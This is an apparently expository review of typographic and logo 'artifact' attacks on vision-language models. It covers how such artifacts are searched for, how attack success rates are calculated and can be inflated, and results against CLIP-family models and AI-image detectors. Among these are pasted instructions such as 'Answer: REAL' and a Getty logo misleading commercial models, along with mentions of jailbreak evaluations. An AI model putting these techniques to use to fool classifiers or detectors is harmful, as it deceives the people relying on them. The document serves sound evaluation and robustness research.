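1. An algorithm creates 30 synthetic patches with an image generator. It adjusts the generator's input and internal activations until each patch tends to turn envelopes into cartons wherever it appears in the picture. A second classifier helps to stop the patches from simply looking like cartons. The ten most effective patches go on to the next step.
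2. The classifier processes these ten patches and 265,457 natural images. For each one, the algorithm records the vector from the layer just before the class scores.
3. The algorithm calculates the cosine similarity between the natural and synthetic vectors and keeps the 300 natural images closest to any synthetic patch. It skips images for which the classifier already has "carton" among its ten most likely classes.
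4. It pastes these 300 images at random positions onto 50 photos of envelopes and keeps the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in "carton".

Before comparing the vectors in step 3, the algorithm gives less weight to entries that differ widely among the synthetic patches. If $\mu_j$ is the average of entry $j$ over the ten patches and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation, its weight is approximately

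$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

An entry keeps most of its weight if its value is similar in all ten patches, since it is then more likely to be involved in fooling the classifier than an entry that is high in only a few, which may be incidental. The algorithm also scales each synthetic patch's vector according to how well the patch worked. But cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so this second adjustment, as the paper describes it, can do little more than remove the least effective patch.

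Trying all 265,457 natural images on 50 photos would take about 13.3 million evaluations for each pair of classes, but the method tries only 300, which takes 15,000. The classifier has to process the natural images only once, because their vectors are the same for every pair. Most of the remaining computation goes into creating the synthetic patches. In a test on 100 random pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues found that varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference to the final result. Screening more natural images improved it, which suggests that similarity to a synthetic patch only roughly predicts which images will work.

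This shortcut requires much more access to the classifier than an artifact search does. Creating the synthetic patches requires the classifier's gradients, and comparing them with natural images requires the output of an inner layer. Qraitem and colleagues needed only the predicted labels. SNAFUE also tailors its patches to one original class and one target, whereas the impact score favours artifacts that work on pictures from all the other classes.

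*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to look for natural images even though the synthetic patches already fool the classifier. People often find synthetic patches hard to describe. Even when a patch looks like something familiar, it may fool the model through a pattern that people don't notice. And failures in real use often involve unusual natural features or combinations of them.

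Using natural images has limitations, several of which also affect artifact searches. Casper and colleagues (2022) note that SNAFUE can't find a feature that is missing from its image collection. It can also return images that resemble the target class, such as pictures of African elephants when the target was "Indian elephant". Those pictures had passed the filter in step 3, much as the "Japan Cloud" logo passed the filter for exact class names. In other cases the chosen images share several features, such as brown fur, eyes and green grass, and a person can't tell which of them matters. The same problem arises with a logo that has a distinctive colour, shape and slogan.

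A search for artifacts could use part of SNAFUE's shortcut without gradients. With a public CLIP model, an attacker could encode each of the 87,000 artifacts once, on its own, and rank them by similarity to the description of the target class. Pasting only the closest 2,000 onto ten pictures would take 20,000 evaluations instead of 870,000. Qraitem and colleagues name faster search methods as future work, and their published code would make this one easy to test. The search would very likely find the Airbus emblem for Airbus, but it might miss the Wi-Fi icon if that icon only has an effect as part of a larger picture.

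## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of test pictures on which an attack worked. Some researchers count an attack as successful only if the model outputs the attacker's chosen class, while others count any wrong answer. Many leave out pictures that the model gets wrong without the attack.

### Which successes and which pictures

Artifact attacks are targeted, so they succeed only when the model predicts the target class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so its success rate on the same pictures is at least as high as the targeted rate.

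The success rate also depends on which pictures are counted. Suppose an attacker pastes "senors" onto 100 portraits of people who aren't seniors. Without the word, the model labels 90 of them correctly. It still labels 80 of those 90 correctly when a blank patch covers the spot where the word will go. With the word in place, the model labels 68 portraits "senior": 60 of those 80, 6 of the 10 it got wrong only with the blank patch, and 2 of the 10 it got wrong from the start.

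| Pictures in the test | Labelled "senior" | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Correct without the word | 66 of 90 | 73% |
| Correct with the blank patch | 60 of 80 | 75% |

Someone running an age filter would care most about the 68%, since it includes every portrait wrongly labeled "senior". The 75% is more useful for studying the word itself, because it leaves out portraits on which the word may have worked by covering something up.

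### The formula with the masking check

The ICCV 2025 study uses the last of these definitions. Qraitem and colleagues count the successes and divide by $N$, the number of pictures in the test:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x : f_\theta(x \oplus a) = c^{*} \text{ and } f_\theta(x_{\text{blank}}) = \hat{c}\}|}{N}$$

Here $x_{\text{blank}}$ is the picture with a blank patch in place of the artifact. The numerator counts the pictures that the model assigns to the target class $c^{*}$ with the artifact $a$ pasted on, but to the correct class $\hat{c}$ with the blank patch.

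$N$ is the number of pictures that pass the masking check, not the number that the researchers started with. Every picture in the test therefore meets the second condition already, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{ASR} = P\left(f_\theta(x \oplus a) = c^{*} \mid f_\theta(x_{\text{blank}}) = \hat{c}\right)$$

which is the share of passing pictures that move to the target class. In the example, this is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Anyone who reads $N$ as the full set of pictures would divide the same 60 successes by 100 and get 60%.

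The formula never uses the model's answer for the clean picture. For example, a model might label a young man "senior" because he is standing under a banner for a senior centre. If the blank patch covers the banner, the model may get his age right, and the picture enters the test even though the model was wrong about the clean version. Such cases are probably rare.

A bigger complication is that $N$ changes with the artifact's position and the model. A patch over the middle of a portrait hides more of the face than one at the top edge, so fewer portraits pass, and those that do are likely to be the easiest for the model to classify. The success rates for two positions are therefore measured on different sets of pictures. The study doesn't report how many pictures passed in any of its experiments.

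The problem can be severe when a model is inaccurate to begin with. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) pasted text onto images and asked VLMs whether each image was real or fake. Their success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly without the text. On one dataset, GLM-4.6V-Flash, answering without a reasoning step, recognised only 95 of 1,000 fake images. Pasting "Answer: REAL" onto the fakes had a success rate of 48%, or about 46 of those 95 images. That is under 5% of all the fakes, because the model had already misclassified the other 905 without any attack. With only 95 images, the rate also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Pasted text also made the model call 94% of the real photos it had classified correctly fake, a rate based on about 850 images.

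### What the masking check leaves open

The masking check rules out the possibility that the prediction changed because the artifact covered something the model needed to classify the image. It is also some evidence against the idea that any opaque shape at that spot would change the prediction, because the blank patch is such a shape. But lettering has sharp edges, strong contrast and a texture that a blank patch lacks, so a model might misclassify any photo with writing across the top, whatever the writing means.

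In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested a real-world version of the blank patch. They took 1,162 photos of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object, and made copies with the word covered in the note's colour. The 22 models in their main comparison classified 97% to 99.6% of the blank-note copies correctly. With the word visible, one version of OpenAI's CLIP fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. The blank notes did almost no harm, so the writing clearly caused the drop.

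It is still unclear whether any word would have done the same. Westerhoff and colleagues gave each model only two possible answers, the object and the word on the note, so every mistake counted as a success for the word. A model confused into guessing at random would still have been right about half the time. This model's accuracy of 33.9% is far below that, so the words must have pulled it towards a particular answer. Most models in the comparison stayed above 50%, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

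### Two-class tasks and random content

The number of classes determines how often a mistake lands on the target by accident. Suppose a pasted item has no connection with any class but causes errors on a share $e$ of the pictures. If those errors spread evenly over the $C - 1$ wrong classes, the attack appears to succeed on

$$\frac{e}{C - 1}$$

of them. With errors on 20% of pictures, the accidental success rate would be:

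| Task | Classes | Accidental success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender or smiling | 2 | 20% |
| Age | 4 | 6.7% |
| Country | 211 | 0.1% |

A targeted rate of 20% would be strong evidence of a real association in the country task but could be meaningless in the gender task. In a two-class task, targeted and untargeted success are the same.

A model's errors usually aren't spread evenly across the possible answers. When a model can't classify an image, it may default to one answer, which makes attacks towards that answer look powerful. In one detector that Lee and colleagues tested, random words changed the result to "real" for 21% of correctly identified fakes, but to "fake" for only 0.2% of real photos. Testing both directions helps to expose this. A two-class model that always answered "man" regardless of the picture would give a success rate of 100% for the target "man" and 0% for "woman",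 an average of 50%. Such a default can't produce rates well above 50% in both directions. Qraitem and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two directions in the gender and smiling tasks.

The direct remedy is a control that resembles the artifact but has no link with the target class. It should match the artifact in size, position and colours, and any text should also match in length and font. Lee and colleagues used pairs of random words such as "piano basket", which has as many characters as "Answer: REAL". For a logo, a suitable control would be another company's logo with similar colours.

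*SLANT*, the earlier search for logos, included randomly chosen logos as a control, but the ICCV 2025 study reports no control with random content. It compares the model's confidence in the target class with and without artifacts, and a random word could have raised that confidence too. The study's search had already pasted about 87,000 items onto opposing-class images, so the median impact score for each type could have served as a control, showing the effect of a typical word or logo without further tests.

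A control rate can change the meaning of a result completely. If an artifact succeeds on 75% of pictures and random text on 5%, the artifact's content explains nearly all the effect. If random text succeeds on 60%, the content adds little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a related point about tests for unsafe models. Let $q_1$ be an attack's success rate on unsafe models and $q_0$ its success rate on safe ones. When the attack fails once, the evidence that the model is safe, in bits, is

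$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}\right|$$

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that the model is safe. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a single failed attack gives 3.17 bits, which multiplies the odds by nine. With the same $q_1$, it gives only about 0.6 bits if $q_0 = 0.85$ and none if $q_0 = 0.9$. Someone using an artifact test to check whether a model has been repaired therefore needs to know $q_0$, how often the attack succeeds on a model without the weakness.

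### Averages and "up to" figures

Qraitem and colleagues average most of their headline results over several datasets, and some over all their models as well. An average of 75% could mean that the attack succeeds about 75% of the time for every target, or that it succeeds on every picture for half of the targets and on 50% of pictures for the other half. An attacker usually wants one particular target, and the average may be far from the success rate for that target.

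An average success rate also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose an attack moves 90 of 100 pictures to one target but only 2 of 10 pictures to another. The mean of the two rates is 55%, but pooling the pictures gives 92 of 110, or 84%. The two methods can differ in practice because the masking check leaves different numbers of pictures for different targets. Averaging across tasks adds another problem, because two-class and many-class tasks have different rates of accidental success. The number of classes isn't always clear in the ICCV 2025 study, which describes its aircraft task as predicting aircraft models but shows artifacts for the manufacturers Airbus and Boeing.

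"Up to" figures have the opposite problem, since they describe only the best result. Their abstract reports that some combinations of artifacts reach 100%, while the results section describes "near 100% attack success in some instances". A maximum tends to rise with the number of settings tested, even if nothing about the attack improves. For example, take 50 settings in which the true success rate is 85%, and test each on 20 pictures. The chance that at least one setting scores a perfect 20 out of 20 is

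$$1 - (1 - 0.85^{20})^{50} \approx 86\%$$

if the results are independent. A researcher could then truthfully report success rates of "up to 100%" for an attack that fails on about one picture in seven.

An attack can also get a perfect score on a small test and still fail fairly often. With 20 successes out of 20, the true success rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the same confidence, an attacker would need 299 successes in a row, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Kaur gets the same number for the reverse problem of showing that a model misbehaves less than 1% of the time.

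### One attempt or several

In the examples so far, the attacker pastes one chosen artifact onto every picture. An attacker who can see the model's outputs might instead try several artifacts on each picture and stop when one works. Counting a picture as a success if any attempt works gives a higher rate, sometimes much higher.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this difference behind a published comparison of jailbreaks, methods for getting a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. One method had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. But the first method generated 392 replies to each request and put forward the most promising one, while the rival had a single reply. If each attempt has a success probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ works is

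$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 chatbot 50 times, with a setting that made its replies highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same requests in an earlier evaluation. The two studies used different automatic judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but simple repetition may account for much of the jailbreak methods' success.

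Repetition alone doesn't help against CLIP, which returns the same answer whenever it receives the same picture. The attacker has to change the artifact or its position. Three artifacts that each work on 60% of pictures would together succeed on 94% if their failures were independent. If all three fail on the same stubborn 40% of pictures, the rate stays at 60%. Only a record of which artifact worked on which picture can settle this. (The same formula with two artifacts gives a baseline for pasting both into one picture.)

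Qraitem and colleagues fix each artifact and its position before the final test, so their success rates appear to be for one attempt per picture. But they don't say how many top-ranked artifacts they keep for each target, or whether a reported rate is the average across those artifacts or the rate for the best one.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of success rates. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing success after 392 attempts with success after one fails this condition. It is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, which would be a mistake however many patients were in the trial.

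This condition affects the claim in Qraitem and colleagues' conference slides that their text artifacts work better than typographic attacks. The text artifacts are the best results of a large search, while the typographic attack uses a single fixed string, the name of the target class. It is fair to compare the two as attacks because the final test uses new pictures. But the result doesn't show that other words are generally more misleading than the class name. Showing that would require giving the typographic attack its own search, for example over different fonts or phrases containing the name.

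The other condition, measurement validity, requires that the reported numbers accurately measure those quantities. In the evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, between 31% and 52% of supposedly harmful requests succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the chatbot. Many of these requests were harmless, such as a request to explain how adult websites charge subscribers. An image test has a similar weakness if its labels are doubtful. For example, if a portrait labelled "adult" shows a 65-year-old, a classifier that changes its answer from "adult" to "senior" has hardly made an error.

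Scoring mistakes can also create differences that don't exist. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the scorer recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. A scorer that is 80% accurate on each system produces measured rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. It has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

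CLIP always picks a class from the list, but with LLaVA someone has to decide whether a reply such as "an older teenager" counts as Teen or Adult. Lee and colleagues count invalid or incomplete replies as failed attacks, which makes a model that often gives unusable replies look more robust than it is.

To interpret a success rate or compare it with another, a reader needs these facts:

| Fact | Qraitem and colleagues |
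|---|---|
| Whether success means the target class or any wrong class | Target class |
| Which pictures count, and how many | Those that pass the masking check; no numbers |
| How many classes the model chooses from | Clear for most tasks, unclear for aircraft |
| How often the model predicts the target with nothing pasted on | Average confidence only |
| How often it does so with random text or an irrelevant logo | Not reported |
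| How many attempts the attacker has per picture | Apparently one |
| Whether selection and testing use different pictures | Yes |
| How averages combine targets, datasets and models | Partly; the supplement separates datasets |
| How written replies become classes | Not reported |
| The artifact's size, opacity and position | A tenth of the image size, opaque, best position found |

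## Success rates across datasets, image settings and models

Plain text was the most effective type of artifact in the ICCV 2025 study, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Qraitem and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% for single artifacts, but the rates varied with the subject of the picture, the artifact's position and the model.

When a graphic contains text, the lettering probably accounts for much of its effect on the model. For Airbus, the search found the logos of Abacus and Arby's, a sandwich chain. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that the model has linked these brands, or their style of lettering, with aircraft manufacturers. A simpler explanation is that both names share several letters with "Airbus", as do the plain-text artifacts "ABUS" and "Areus". Plain text may work better than such logos because a word alone can fill the whole artifact,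 while in a logo it shares the space with a drawing.

### Five tasks from four datasets

Qraitem and colleagues mention five datasets in their abstract, but the paper describes five tasks using four datasets, because the gender and age tasks use the same portraits.

| Task | Dataset | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | FairFace | Male, Female |
| Age | FairFace | Child, Teen, Adult, Elderly |
| Smiling | CelebA | Smiling, Frowning |
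| Aircraft | FGVC Aircraft | Described as aircraft models, but the example targets are Airbus and Boeing |
| Country | Country211 | 211 in the dataset; example targets include Japan, Brazil and South Korea |

FGVC Aircraft contains 100 aircraft variants from a few dozen manufacturers. The model might have chosen among all the variants, among the manufacturers, or only between Airbus and Boeing, and these tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The examples also include artifacts for "Brown Hair", which belongs to none of the five tasks. CelebA labels hair colour, so the researchers may have run a sixth task without listing it.

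### Why portraits are easier to attack

All three types of artifact worked better on the portrait tasks than on aircraft and countries, and the difference was especially clear for text. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that models may have learned more links between words and human traits because text on the web often appears with people. They also suggest that recognising an aircraft depends more on fine visual detail, which might make a model less likely to rely on text.

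The portrait tasks also have fewer classes, so when the model makes an error, it is more likely to choose the target class by chance. With many classes, an artifact also has to raise the target's score above those of many other classes, some of which it may raise too. For example, a Brazilian street scene might score 0.24 for Brazil, 0.21 for China and 0.20 for Japan (these numbers are also invented). Adding an "ASIA center" logo, one of the artifacts for Japan, might change the scores to 0.23, 0.27 and 0.26. The model would then answer "China", and the attack would fail. It would have succeeded if Brazil and Japan had been the only options.

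Some of the portrait classes are also similar. CelebA records only whether a person is smiling, so the class "Frowning" presumably includes people with neutral faces. CLIP may give the two classes nearly equal scores for such a face, and a weak artifact could then change its prediction. The same applies to adults in late middle age in the age task. The masking check, by contrast, makes the country task harder to attack. CLIP correctly classifies well under half of the photos in Country211, and those are likely to contain strong clues such as a flag or a famous building, so the test leaves out many of the photos that would be easiest to flip.

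The exact-name filter may widen the gap for text. "Man" and "Child" have many related words, and the search found "Mr" and "Father" for Man and "KID" for Child. Airbus has few synonyms, so the search was limited to words that only look similar.

A later experiment kept the number of classes almost constant. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, started from existing logos, preserved their outlines and searched for the colours, size and position that would make CLIP predict a chosen class. They did this separately for each picture, with up to 200 rounds of 20 variants. Their main goal was to fool the model on a normal photo and its infrared counterpart at once, but they also report results for the normal photos alone:

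| Dataset | Correct class of the pictures | Options | Recoloured logo | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Various | 30 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| RGBDT500 | Various | 31 | 45.3% | 0% |
| LasHeR | Person | 31 | 73.0% | 0% |
| CrowdHuman | Person | 31 | 91.4% | 0% |

With about 30 classes to choose from in each case, images of people were much easier to redirect to another class than images of other things. This supports the idea that success depends on the subject as well as the number of classes. But "person" is a very general label, and it may score only slightly higher than the alternatives even on an unaltered image. The experiment also redirected images of people to other object classes, such as horses, and didn't change a person's apparent age or gender.

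Zhang and colleagues paired the logos with targets they resemble, such as Ferrari's horse with "horse" and Evernote's elephant with "elephant", so the high rates don't show that the logos worked through a spurious correlation. *SLANT*'s manual check, which removed logos that depict the target, would have excluded these logos. The comparison also lacks the logos in their original colours, so it doesn't show how much the colour search added.

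The number of classes probably explains part of the gap in the ICCV 2025 study, but the published results don't show how much. One test would be to repeat the country task with only Japan and Brazil as options. Another would be to compare the gender and age tasks, which both use FairFace portraits but have two and four classes respectively.

### Position

All three types of artifact worked best in the top middle of the image, where text reached success rates of up to 70%. Graphics without text had lower rates that varied less with position. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that models have learned to give the top of an image more weight because headlines, labels and watermarks often appear there. They didn't count where text appears in the training images.

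Cropping could account for the weaker results at the sides. CLIP's standard preprocessing keeps only the central square of an image, which removes a sixth of the width from each side of a 3:2 photo. If the researchers pasted the artifacts before this step, it would have cut off at least part of any artifact in a corner. Cropping can't explain why artifacts worked better at the top middle than at the bottom middle.

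Lee and colleagues got a different result with two detectors of AI-generated images. They placed three kinds of misleading text and a logo at six positions on 200 pictures that both detectors had classified correctly. The average success rates were:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 35.4% | 34.3% | 36.0% |
| Bottom | 36.5% | 37.9% | 35.6% |

The top centre had the lowest rate, though the rates differed by less than four percentage points across positions, which could be partly chance. The averages also combine opposite patterns, since one detector was more vulnerable to items at the bottom (38.7%, against 32.3% at the top) and the other to items at the top (38.2%, against 34.7% at the bottom). An attacker who chooses the top centre because it worked on CLIP may therefore be choosing a poor position for another model.

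### Size, opacity and image quality

The ICCV 2025 study's standard artifact size, a tenth of the image, probably refers to area rather than width. CLIP usually works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a square artifact with a tenth of the area would be about 71 pixels across, while one with a tenth of the width would be 22 pixels across. In a separate test, Qraitem and colleagues shrank the artifacts to a fortieth of the image size, and text was still the most effective type. If "size" meant width, those artifacts would have been less than 6 pixels across, too small for a legible word.

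They also varied the opacity $\alpha$ from 1.0, which hides everything underneath, down to 0.1. Each pixel under the artifact becomes

$$x' = \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\, x$$

where $a$ is the artifact's colour at that point and $x$ is the original picture's. Smaller and fainter artifacts worked less well. Graphics without text lost effectiveness fastest, which is awkward for an attacker who chooses them because they are less conspicuous than words.

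Lee and colleagues found that the gains from larger and more opaque items soon level off. Raising the font size from 2% to 4% of the picture's shorter side increased the average success rate from 22.7% to 32.4%, but a further increase to 10% added only about four points. At the standard font size of 6%, the rate rose with opacity as follows:

| Opacity | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
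| Average success rate | 12.5% | 24.4% | 30.4% | 33.4% | 34.1% | 34.3% |

At 5% opacity, text that a person could easily overlook changed one in eight answers. Both detectors had classified all these pictures correctly without an overlay, so the faint overlays caused the errors. But the test didn't include equally faint random words, so some of these errors may not have depended on what the text said.

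The attacks succeeded more often when Lee and colleagues compressed the attacked pictures as JPEG files or reduced their resolution. The detectors also made more mistakes on compressed or low-resolution pictures without overlays, so the changes had probably weakened the evidence in the photo itself. Li and colleagues tested other image changes and found that VLMs kept reporting text in wordless logos that had been flipped, rotated or blurred. Covering part of the logo reduced the error most.

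### Choosing captions instead of classes

Qraitem and colleagues also tested the attack on retrieval, using Flickr30K, a collection of photos with human-written captions. The model has to pick the caption that best fits each photo. Graphics with text succeeded on 83.4% of photos, graphics without text on 63.8% and plain text on 63.4%.

Plain text thus no longer has the highest success rate. This may be because the captions mostly describe everyday scenes and activities. A word like "senors" has an obvious match among four age groups, but not among thousands of captions about people in parks and streets.

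The supplement doesn't define success for this task. A success rate of 83.4% would be remarkable if the attack had to make the model choose one particular caption, but much easier to reach if any wrong caption counted, because many captions describe similar scenes and the model sometimes picks a wrong one even without an artifact. The results show that artifacts disrupt retrieval, but they are weak evidence that an attacker can control which caption the model picks.

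### CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA

OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable of the three kinds of model that Qraitem and colleagues compared. SigLIP and LLaVA were moderately less vulnerable than CLIP, and about as vulnerable as each other.

SigLIP, developed at Google, also compares image and text embeddings but learns them differently. Instead of making the captions in a batch compete for each picture, its training treats every combination of a picture and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question. For picture $x_i$ and caption $t_j$, the error is

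$$\ell_{ij} = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-z_{ij}\left(\frac{s(x_i, t_j)}{\tau} + b\right)\right)\right)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the caption belongs to the picture and −1 if it doesn't, and $b$ is a learned offset. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that this independent treatment of the pairs may limit how strongly a model learns spurious links.

It isn't clear why the training objective would make a difference, since reading a book title helps a model accept the right caption and reject the others under either objective. Google also trained SigLIP on its own collection of web images, so the models differ in data as well as objective. Separating the two effects would require training both kinds of model on the same image-caption pairs.

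For LLaVA, the researchers point to the smaller, curated data, such as COCO, used to connect its image encoder to the language model. This data probably contains few logos. But LLaVA's developers kept the image encoder, a CLIP model, unchanged during this training, so it retains whatever CLIP had learned about logos. Any protection must therefore come from later parts of the system or from the way LLaVA answers.

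Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that part of the effect is lost between the encoder and the written answer. They altered pictures to fool CLIP, then gave them to six models that write text, including two versions of LLaVA. On average, 29.9% of the captions for normal photos mentioned the target as present in the scene. When the researchers asked the models to identify objects, the figure was 23.4%. Two of the six models use a different image encoder from the one attacked, which may have lowered these averages.

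Training extra layers for a particular task doesn't necessarily remove the weakness either. In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues attacked three hateful-meme detectors that each added trained layers to an unchanged CLIP model. Placing several logos in the corners of the images reduced the accuracy of two detectors to about 50%, and those two recognised almost no hateful memes.

### Encoder size and training data

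The largest of the three image encoders compared in the ICCV 2025 study was the most vulnerable to text, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to read text. Each encoder's name gives the network's size (B for base, L for large) and the width of each image patch in pixels. The last column assumes a 224 by 224 pixel picture with an artifact covering a tenth of it.

| Encoder | Layers | Patches per picture | Artifact's area in patches |
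|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 12 | 49 | About 5 |
| ViT-B-16 | 12 | 196 | About 20 |
| ViT-L-14 | 24 | 256 | About 26 |

ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 have the same number of layers, so a difference between them would mainly reflect ViT-B-16's smaller patches. ViT-L-14 has a much larger network than ViT-B-16 but only slightly smaller patches, so a difference between those two would reflect network size more than patch size.

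Models trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection of web images, were only slightly more robust than those trained on LAION. The paper's list of models gives the LAION version as LAION-2B, but its results refer to "Laion400M", which has only 400 million image-text pairs. If the researchers used the smaller version, the two groups of models differed in the amount of training data as well as in how it was filtered.

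Qraitem and colleagues explain that DataComp's filters select for image quality and similarity to established benchmarks, and don't aim to remove text or logos. The best-known DataComp collection also uses CLIP to select images that match their captions, so it probably shares LAION's bias towards captions that repeat words visible in the image. The result is therefore weak evidence about stricter filters, such as the one Lin and colleagues used to remove images with text.

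### Transfer between models

Qraitem and colleagues measured how well artifacts found on one model work on another. For each type of artifact, they made a grid of success rates, with a row for each model used in the search and a column for each model attacked. Rates remained high across the grid and dropped most when artifacts found on other models were used against SigLIP.

They summarise the result as up to 90% effectiveness, which could mean two things. Write $T_{mn}$ for the success rate on model $n$ of artifacts found on model $m$. The figure could be the highest value of $T_{mn}$ between two different models, or it could be the highest share of the original effect that survives:

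$$\frac{T_{mn}}{T_{mm}}$$

An artifact that succeeds on 80% of pictures on the first model and 72% on the second keeps 90% of its effect, but its success rate on the second model is 72%. The grid shows success rates, which suggests that the 90% figure is a success rate, but the paper's introduction says that artifacts "retain" up to 90% effectiveness, which suggests that it is the share of the effect kept. Either way, the figure is for the best pair of models, not a typical one.

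Some of the models are also closely related. Different sizes of OpenAI's CLIP share the same training data, and LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder. Transferring artifacts between such models is useful to an attacker but doesn't show that the same artifacts would fool an unrelated system. The SigLIP results are better evidence, because success rates were still substantial even though SigLIP's objective and training data both differ from CLIP's.

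Comparing $T_{mn}$ with $T_{nn}$, the success rate of artifacts found on the private model itself, would show how much an attacker loses by not having access to that model. A low $T_{mn}$ alone might only mean that the private model is hard to fool with any artifact. An attacker could also search on several public models at once and keep the artifacts that work on all of them, which should favour artifacts that are less specific to one model.

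### Logos on detectors of AI-generated images

Lee and colleagues tested logos on newer systems in September 2026. They pasted one of five items at the top centre of each picture: two random words, a class label such as "REAL", an instruction such as "Answer: REAL", a file path containing the label, or a logo. They used the logo of Getty Images, a photo agency, to make fakes pass as real, and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI system, to make real photos look fake. They chose both logos by hand, without searching for artifacts, and didn't test combinations.

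Three of the seven systems were designed to detect generated images: Ivy-xDetector, Veritas++ and BusterX++. Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.6V-Flash are general models with downloadable weights, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 are commercial. The pictures came from two collections, Ivy-Fake (1,250 real and 1,250 fake) and GenImage (909 real and 1,000 fake). The table gives the success rates on GenImage, again only for pictures each system classified correctly without an overlay.

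| System | Fake to real: Getty logo | Fake to real: random words | Real to fake: Gemini logo | Real to fake: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 4.3% | 34.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.0% | 6.1% | 36.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.8, direct | 49.9% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 26.1% | 6.5% | 75.4% | 18.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, direct | 17.9% | 8.4% | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning | 31.0% | 17.0% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
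| BusterX++, direct | 17.0% | 5.8% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| BusterX++, reasoning | 24.1% | 2.2% | 35.2% | 13.7% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 35.9% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Veritas++ | 28.7% | 16.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Both commercial models were far more vulnerable to the logos than to random words, in both directions. The same was true on Ivy-Fake, where a single Getty logo, used without any search, misled GPT-5.4 on 46.0% of fakes and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31.8%, compared with 3.9% and 6.9% for random words.

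Both systems detected fakes poorly even without an overlay. GPT-5.4 recognised 538 of the 1,000 fakes in GenImage, and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 329. With the Getty logo added, GPT-5.4 misclassified about 317 of the fakes it had recognised, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 125. If the logo corrected none of the earlier errors, GPT-5.4 then accepted about 78% of all the fakes as real and Claude Sonnet 5 about 80%. The two were then almost equally unreliable on fakes, although the logo misled GPT-5.4 much more often.

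Random words are an imperfect control for a logo, because an unrelated company's logo might also make a picture look professionally published. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the lettering from that of the design, because Getty's logo consists of the company's name. Both logos carry some real information, because a Getty watermark is weak evidence that a photo is genuine, and Google's Gemini app puts a visible mark on the images it generates.

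On fakes from GenImage, the Getty logo was slightly more effective than any of the text overlays against both commercial models. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 58.9% of the fakes, compared with 51.7% for the instruction. Text was far more effective at making the models reject real photos. A file path suggesting AI generation made GPT-5.4 reject 83.0% of the real photos it had recognised and Claude Sonnet 5 reject 95.0%. Lee and colleagues observe that models may accept a path suggesting AI generation as evidence but dismiss one suggesting authenticity as misleading.

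The Gemini logo had almost no effect on Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++, and it affected GLM-4.6V-Flash less than random words did. The logo may have failed on Ivy-xDetector because that model tends to answer "real" when a picture contains text. Lee and colleagues pasted either a logo supporting the correct answer or random words onto images that Ivy-xDetector had misclassified. On 50 real photos it had called fake, the Getty logo corrected 96% of the errors and random words corrected 74%. On 50 fakes it had called real, the Gemini logo and random words each corrected only 2%.

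Reasoning before answering usually made the models more vulnerable. Three of the systems can answer directly or after writing out their reasoning. Across the four misleading overlays, attacks on these systems succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons. In some cases, the written reasoning cited the pasted text as evidence. With the Getty logo on GenImage, however, reasoning reduced the success rate against Qwen3.8 from 49.9% to 26.1%.

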